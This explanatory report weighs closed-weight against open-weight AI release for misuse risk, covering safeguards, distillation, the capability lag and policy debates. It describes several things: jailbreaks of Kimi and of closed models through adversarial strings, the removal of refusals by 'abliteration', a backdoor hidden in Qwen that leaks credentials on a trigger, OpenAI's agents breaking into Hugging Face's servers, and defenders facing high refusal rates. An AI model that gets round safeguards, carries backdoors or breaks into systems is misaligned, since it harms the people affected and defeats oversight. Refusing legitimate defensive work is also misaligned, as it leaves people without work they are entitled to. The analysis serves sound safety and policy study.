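# Do closed-weight AI models reduce misuse compared with open-weight release, and what does distillation change?

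## Open weights, closed weights, safeguards and distillation

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes the model open-weight. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and offer access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so every request passes through a service they control. In late 2026, the most capable models, called frontier models, are closed-weight, and the best open-weight models are some months behind.

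Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether keeping weights private reduces malicious use. They worry most about cyber attacks and biological weapons, because a model that can find flaws in software or explain laboratory work can help an attacker as readily as a defender. Distillation complicates the dispute because a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers and copy some of the closed model's ability without access to its weights.

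### What a person who holds the weights can do

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one external hard drive. Anyone can copy the files and pass them on, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

Running such a model is harder than copying it. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of weights, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives its size as about 5.6 terabytes in a common 16-bit format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Both are far too large for a single consumer graphics card, so a user has to own or rent data-centre hardware. But a user who does can run the model "without interacting with its maker", as the newsletter Interconnected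 wrote of K3.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means changing the weights through further training. This is cheap for small models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the trigger appeared, the altered model disclosed a project's credentials. That model has roughly 7 billion weights, a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's count, so the low cost does not apply to the largest releases. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the provider can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

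The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI says one benefit of open weights is that firms can run models privately. A firm's data then never reaches a model provider, and no provider can change or retire a model the firm depends on. AISI says private use is also dangerous, because copies can run "on private systems beyond monitoring".

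An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for enough information about the training data that others could build a comparable system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this information, although Mozilla campaigns for open technology and had reason to find some that did. Full releases are possible but rare; a Swiss public consortium released weights, data and training code together. The press often uses "open source" more loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, taking open source to mean that the source code is public.

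Licences also differ. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro allows use, modification and redistribution, but a company that resells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These differences do little to prevent misuse, because an attacker who has the weights can do without the training data, and a licence won't deter someone planning a crime.

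### From internal use to published weights

There are several degrees of access between a secret model and one whose weights anyone can download. At the most restricted level, only the developer's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed test environments and release to customers. Outsiders learn little about models at this stage. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) cautions in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before selling a model that could match it.

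The next group is customers whom the developer has vetted. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The arrangement began in June 2026, when Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised security model that OpenAI launched in November through a comparable programme, Daybreak.

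Restrictions of this sort can be brief. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put its GPT-6.2 models, with comparable cyber abilities, on general sale about two weeks after GPT-6 Cyber appeared. Ordinary customers get those abilities behind safeguards that OpenAI calls its strongest yet, so the article goes too far in concluding that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. Attackers have them only to the extent that the safeguards fail.

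Many models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text they produce on the way to an answer, and services open to the general public differ in how much of it they show. OpenAI shows users the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools, but withholds the trace itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that traces can contain information the answer omits, which makes them valuable for training another model. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attacks still recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0 per cent of the time under its original safeguards, and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2 per cent of the time.

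Another provider may show the whole trace, which gives would-be copiers more to work with, but the provider can still monitor accounts and close them. A provider that publishes the weights gives up that control too, and anyone who runs the model can see everything it writes, including the trace.

Moonshot has released its models in stages, keeping Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro closed to outsiders at first. K3 was available only on the company's platform from 16 July 2026 until the weights were released on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro was available only through an API for twelve days.

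### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or stops misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes safeguards in the model itself from safeguards in the system around it. Someone who downloads published weights gets only the safeguards in the model, because the download includes none of the developer's service.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Once the weights are public |
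|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the model | Stays, though a holder can try to train the knowledge back in |
| Unlearning (further training meant to remove particular knowledge) | In the model | Stays, with the same weakness |
| Refusal training (teaching the model to decline harmful requests) | In the model | Stays until a holder removes it, which is often easy |
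| Classifiers (separate programs that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones) | Around the model | Only where the person running a copy installs them |
| Handing risky requests to a weaker model | Around the model | Only where the person running a copy sets it up |
| Monitoring, account bans and vetting of customers | Around the model | The developer loses them for every private copy |
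| Hiding the reasoning trace | Around the model | Lost |
| Repairing a safeguard or withdrawing the model | Around the model | Lost for copies already downloaded |

Anthropic's Fable relies heavily on the outer layer. When Fable 5 launched, certain requests about cyber attack, biology, chemistry or distillation went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nachez notes in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes this layer as a configuration applied while the model runs, separate from the weights. The same weights can therefore serve as both Fable and Mythos. A thief who stole the weights would not get the layer with them, so a closed model's safeguards depend on the security of the computers that hold its weights.

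A company that hosts an open-weight model such as Kimi for its customers can still install its own classifiers. But a user who dislikes one host's filter can switch to another host or run a private copy with no filter. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell hosting and chips to people who run open models, wrote in a joint paper covered by Help Net Security that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

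The only safeguards certain to come with open weights are those the developer built into them, and refusal training is a weak one. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times, without altering the weights. People can also alter the weights through "abliteration", a technique that makes a model stop refusing. CBS News reported that a search for that word on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models. That figure counts uploads and doesn't measure how many people use the models or for what purpose.

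A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped. It doesn't require access to the weights, so it can work on both closed and open models. Mindgard, a firm that sells security for AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its standing instructions and getting it to respond as if it were running in a test environment. The provider of a closed service has some chance of noticing and fixing such a weakness, but when someone jailbreaks a private copy, only the user sees it happen.

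Developers can try to prevent a model from acquiring a harmful ability by leaving relevant material out of its training, rather than only training it to refuse requests. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training for this reason. According to Metro Libre, the released model solves 81 per cent of the problems in one of Moonshot's in-house security tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. If the figures are right, removing the data lowered the score but left most of the ability in place. However, the figures come from Moonshot, which wanted to publish the model, and outsiders cannot check the test.

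### Misuse and three measures of it

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases where a model acts against its instructions. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users had misused Claude for work that "could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's servers. This was not misuse, because no person had set out to attack the company. Closed weights did not prevent the break-in, but the incident is poor evidence on whether they stop criminals.

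Three terms recur in arguments about misuse:

- Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use.
- Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible.
- Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyber tasks in mid-2026.

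A model can provide a lot of uplift but pose little marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the responses and trains the student to produce similar ones. The responses can be answers, reasoning, or judgments about which of several answers is better. Developers use the technique routinely, often to make a small, cheap model from a large one of their own. Distillation that breaks the terms of the teacher's provider is unauthorised, and OpenAI calls it "adversarial" while some companies call it a distillation attack. The student has its own weights, which its developer can publish, but the classifiers and account checks around the teacher do not transfer to it. OpenAI presents this as a safety problem,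 and it may well be one, but the company also sells access to the teacher and loses money when a rival copies it.

### The leading models in late 2026

Raschka reports that on 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was the top closed-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, with 368 points. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, was the top American open-weight model, at 323.

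| Model | Developer | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | Public service, from November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | Vetted organisations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI (US) | Closed | Public service, from November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI (US) | Closed | Vetted security teams |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Neon | Google (US) | Closed | Google's own services |
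| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | Download, from 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | Download, from 4 November 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open | Download |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open | Download |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | Open | Download |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | Download, from 1 December 2026 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Open | Download |

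The same company, and so the same country, can produce both open and closed models. OpenAI sells closed frontier models and releases the weights of the weaker gpt-oss, while Google releases the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. The stakes are highest for the newest closed models. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, and the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

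Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to them among the models anyone can download. Moonshot unveiled it in October, and the weights have been on Hugging Face since 4 November. In the company's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, where K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, Opus 5.5 91.0 and Astra 100. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions that Moonshot does not run, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, IT之家 reported.

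## The case for keeping the most capable models closed

The case for keeping the best models closed relies heavily on the capability gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the more capable closed models. While the gap lasts, an attacker who wants the strongest model has to get it from a company that can refuse. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out much of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), though they wrote that no model at the time was clearly dangerous enough to need to be kept closed.

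Anthropic and OpenAI now act on this argument, and both sell access to closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, so the company earns money from an arrangement it recommends on safety grounds. AISI, which has no model to sell, contributes an important step in the argument, about the time the lag gives defenders, but it does not ask developers to stop publishing weights.

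In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers' controls on closed models stop a substantial share of misuse. They needn't stop everyone.
2. People who download a model's weights can remove the safeguards in them.
3. For a useful time after a closed model appears, no open-weight model is equally capable.
4. Defenders use that time to find and repair weaknesses.
5. The dangerous ability does not leave through the model's outputs, which means that nobody can distil an equally capable copy without the safeguards.

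If all five are true, keeping a frontier model closed leads to less misuse than publishing it. The difference is largest during the lag, and some of it remains afterward because defenders have by then repaired flaws that attackers would have used.

### What is left if a premise fails

An invented example shows how the premises combine. Suppose criminals with a free copy of a new model would carry out 100 extra attacks a month, the developer's controls would stop 60 of them, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. Keeping the first model closed prevents 360 attacks over those six months, or 180 if the controls stop only 30 a month. If a rival also distils the model and publishes the copy after three months, the total falls to 90. Once an open copy is out, the delay helps only if defenders have used it to make repairs. If those repairs mean that criminals manage 80 attacks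 a month instead of 100, the delay continues to prevent 20 attacks a month.

If the controls stopped no misuse (premise 1), a closed model that anyone could use would help attackers as much as published weights would. The developer could still limit access to organisations it had vetted, which might reduce misuse even where public safeguards fail.

Premise 2 is harder to do without. If safeguards in published weights could withstand attempts to remove them, publishing would be nearly as safe as selling access, and the main remaining advantage of keeping a model closed would be that its developer could fix flaws later. So far there is little sign that safeguards can do this. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release.

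Premise 3 is necessary because keeping a model closed achieves nothing if an attacker can download one just as good. The argument therefore applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI accepted this reasoning when it released gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available.

If defenders waste the time (premise 4), closure only delays attacks, though the delay still benefits the people who would have been victims in those months. Distillation (premise 5) reduces this benefit by shortening the delay. A late or partial copy would leave some of the benefit, while a quick and complete copy with public weights would end it.

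### Why a release is irreversible

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can adjust a classifier, restrict the model to fewer customers or switch it off. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and investigates newly reported jailbreaks around the clock. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. Seger and colleagues wrote that open release has no "undo" function.

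Publishing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem. Attackers will keep the old one because the flaw makes it useful to them, and some honest users will keep it too. Most software updates make a program work better, but a safety update to a model often makes it do less. Seger and colleagues point out that someone who makes nude art with an image generator has a reason to avoid an update that blocks it. Filters released alongside the weights are weaker still. Users could remove the one supplied with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code.

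Open weights can also expose weaknesses in other companies' models. In 2023, researchers used the weights of Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same technique worked against closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

A developer unsure of a model's danger therefore has a reason to wait. It can publish the model later if the danger turns out to be small, having lost only time, but it cannot undo a release if the danger turns out to be large. Seger and colleagues recommended withholding some models "at least initially" for this reason, and expected some to become safe to publish as society's defences improved.

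But a closed model's developer cannot undo everything either, because withdrawing the model does not take back an attack program it has already written for someone. Every open-weight release is irreversible, and most have caused no known disaster, so irreversibility alone does not show that a release will do much harm. The argument for waiting is strong only where there is separate evidence that a model could do serious damage.

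### The lag as preparation time

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. A new closed model can find software flaws that older tools missed. If its developer gives defenders access, they can start repairing those flaws before attackers get an open model with the same skill. The lag is now four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In that time, someone has to find a flaw and write a patch, and the owners of the affected computers have to install it.

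The companies that restrict their models agree that the advantage is temporary. OpenAI wrote of a "narrowing window to prepare" in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and predicted in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber ability will not stay with a few American laboratories for long. These companies argue that restriction gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how defenders use it.

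The largest body of evidence on this comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical in severity.

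Repairs were much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, about one for every fourteen flaws. The ratio is rough because one patch can fix several flaws and the data came from only 33 organisations. Still, the backlog is a problem for premise 4. An attacker with an equally good model could find the unpatched flaws independently, and defenders gain little from finding flaws first if they haven't patched them.

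Mythos Preview, the first of these models, appeared in April. At the pace AISI measured, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so defenders may have longer.

In some cases, defenders completed the whole process. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its service, and they are few compared with the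 Glasswing backlog. Still, they show how early access can protect people.

Preparation is harder in biology because nobody can patch human bodies the way a software company can patch millions of machines overnight. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could make a weapon harder to build but would take time and cooperation from many suppliers. AISI's measurements cover only cyber ability. For biological weapons, the case for keeping models closed therefore relies more on blocking requests and delaying access than on fixing weaknesses in time.

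### From GPT-2 to restricted access

OpenAI tried to buy time in this way in 2019, when the feared harms were much milder. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk of malicious use, such as misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

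OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August and the full model after nine months, an approach it called staged release. Before the full release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that those people had the skill or plans to carry it out (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). The paper also reports that students had by then reproduced GPT-2, and that one group had published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. When OpenAI released the full weights, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

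The episode is weak evidence for closure, because other people could build an equivalent model within months and the original model's writing may have been too poor to be of much use to criminals. It is also weak evidence against closure, because Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe states and other well-resourced groups.

By 2023, Seger and colleagues were concerned with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They borrowed a framework from Shevlane and Dafoe for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. It asks five things:

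- whether each side would get the knowledge anyway, which they call "counterfactual possession"
- whether each side can put the knowledge to use
- how many people will help develop defences
- whether effective fixes exist
- how easily those fixes spread

Publication is often the better choice for ordinary software, because attackers can find many flaws without help, and a patch usually solves the problem and reaches users automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publication favours attackers more with highly capable AI models, because fixes are often partial and nobody can make users adopt them. They did not claim that the models of 2023 were already too dangerous to publish, but for later models they proposed staged release and controlled access for researchers and auditors.

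These alternatives require the developer to keep the weights secure. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to happen often.

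### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to launch partners including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

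In October, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with a three-tier programme. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software, and Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and has the fewest blocks. Anthropic vets applicants for this tier together with the US government.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same each time, so the safeguards explain the different results.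 But this was Anthropic's own test, and openly offensive tasks are easier to catch than disguised ones.

OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

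OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with safeguards and give its full cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers", then to vetted defenders in its Daybreak programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training of the model itself, but that training would be vulnerable if the weights leaked.

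Restrictions also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that some security researchers say the remaining limits in Daybreak's defender tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Willison, an independent developer who was not one of Anthropic's trusted partners, still accepted his exclusion from Mythos Preview. He found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

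## The case for releasing weights

Advocates of open release generally accept that users can strip the safeguards from published weights (premise 2). Some argue that keeping weights closed prevents little harm, while others argue that the harm it prevents is outweighed by what society loses. Better evidence about attackers could settle how much harm closure prevents, but not how much competition or political independence is worth.

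| Argument for release | Bearing on the case for closure | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that open weights add much risk | Questions how much harm there is to prevent | Misuse |
| Closed models fail too | Challenges premise 1 | Misuse |
| Defenders need equally good models | Challenges premise 4 | Misuse |
| Closed weights can leak | Challenges the assumption that they stay private | Misuse |
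| Outsiders can study open weights | Adds a benefit | Research, including research on safeguards |
| The worst accidents will happen inside AI companies | Points to another danger | Accidents |
| Open models lower prices and free customers from one supplier | Adds a benefit | Other goods |
| A few companies should not control the technology | Adds a benefit | Mostly other goods |

### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

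In the invented example above, criminals with a free copy of a new model carried out 100 extra attacks a month. Nobody knows the real figure. If it is close to zero, keeping the weights closed would prevent almost no attacks, however well the developer's controls work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore asked critics of open release to measure marginal risk. The lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and a few of the 25 worked for companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They proposed six steps:

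1. Name the threat, including who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and older tools.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One worked example is automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find flaws in other software. The people who might misuse it range from lone hackers to state-backed teams (step 1). They already had good tools (step 2), including fuzzers, which feed a program masses of odd input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything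 (step 3).

For step 4, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. They also doubted that a closed model's provider would reliably catch one, because security teams look for flaws every day and a provider can't easily tell an attacker's request from a defender's. Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of flawed code, and both models found the problem. Defenders could respond by adding language models to their own tools (step 5), and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not change the balance between attack and defence (step 6).

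Those assumptions need rechecking in 2026. The low rating from 2024 is weak evidence of what would happen if someone published the weights of a model like Mythos Preview.

The six steps do not always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied them to non-consensual sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable and saw few workable defences. Users had fine-tuned open image generators to depict particular people, many of the models ran on a laptop or phone, and there were documented victims.

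Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study could still be right. The study of biological weapons, for example, did not compare a language model's information about pathogens with what people could already find on the internet. Seger and colleagues discussed cyberattacks but gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. The one complete study found that most computer-generated child sexual abuse material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model.

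Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with models already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version was at most slightly better than the best open models on most biology tests, and that it fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model across the company's own tests. The researchers judged the added risk over existing open models to be minimal. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in finding little added risk, but the comparison may overstate the difference because the researchers had not given rival open models the same dangerous training.

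Nobody has yet converted these test scores into numbers of attacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of release, lists six quantities that remain unmeasured. One is how many attackers would need an easy public release to act, and how much harm they would do.

### When a lack of evidence is reassuring

Some advocates conclude that governments should not restrict open models until there is evidence of harm. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. It still supports restrictions only where the evidence of harm meets a minimum level of confidence. The essay also claims that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That has become much harder to defend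 since Mythos Preview, at least for cyberattacks.

The rule works reasonably well for frequent harms. If open models made phishing much worse, banks and email providers would probably notice within months and could adapt their filters. But it works badly for a harm that is rare and irreversible. Suppose a published model brought a 5 per cent chance each year of a deliberately caused epidemic. There would be an 86 per cent chance of no such epidemic in the first three years, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the release was safe, and nobody could recall the weights if an epidemic came later.

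In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They still want governments to use evidence, and they want the first rules to be ones that produce it.

Open release also makes this evidence harder to collect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers cannot trace misuse of published weights to its source. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. A competent criminal using a private copy may leave no sign that a model was involved.

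Another weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that marginal risk is the right way to assess openness, but warns of a "boiling frog" problem. If ten successive releases each raise a novice's chance of building a weapon by two percentage points, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but the total increase is 20 points.

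*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open models did about as well. Releasing gpt-oss therefore added very little, but the best models on that test, including open ones, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

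The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk and then judging each added risk against it. Companies have not agreed on a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines and that some compare their models with competitors' products. A company that does this can call its release safe because a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model.

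### The July 2026 letter

The technology industry made a broader case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and American officials were considering action against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that parts of the administration had tried to restrict such models the year before. One proposal would have made American companies that hosted them liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked these efforts, and K3 revived them.

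Nvidia and Microsoft led a letter supporting open-weight models that mentions neither China nor Moonshot, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The signatories argued against a general ban on open weights, which nobody in Washington was pushing for, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The White House's options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

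By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Palantir, SpaceX and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, held back at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign.

Many signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, wants them cheap. Forlini suspected that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. Anthropic makes its money from closed models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to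 eliminate their open competitors. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which side is right.

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. This conflicts with premise 4, that defenders benefit from a period when attackers lack the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

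The signatories also write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Kapoor and colleagues had similarly warned critics not to assume that a closed release is safe. But premise 1 is only that the controls stop a substantial share of misuse, and listing ways they can fail doesn't refute that without some measure of how often they do.

The signatories also worry that many organisations will depend on the same few closed models and fail together. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that threatened a huge number of computers because so many had Intel or ARM processors. A variety of open models could reduce the danger. But Tse and colleagues observe that many products can also share one open model, and the model's developer cannot make the products' owners install a fix.

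The claim about transparency has more support. With the weights, outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings and test its safeguards with the tools an attacker would use. They can also repeat an experiment after a company has stopped offering the model. Kapoor and colleagues caution that some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data. Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Researchers can do much of this work on models some months behind the frontier, so transparency is a good reason to publish weights eventually but a weaker one to publish the newest model's weights immediately.

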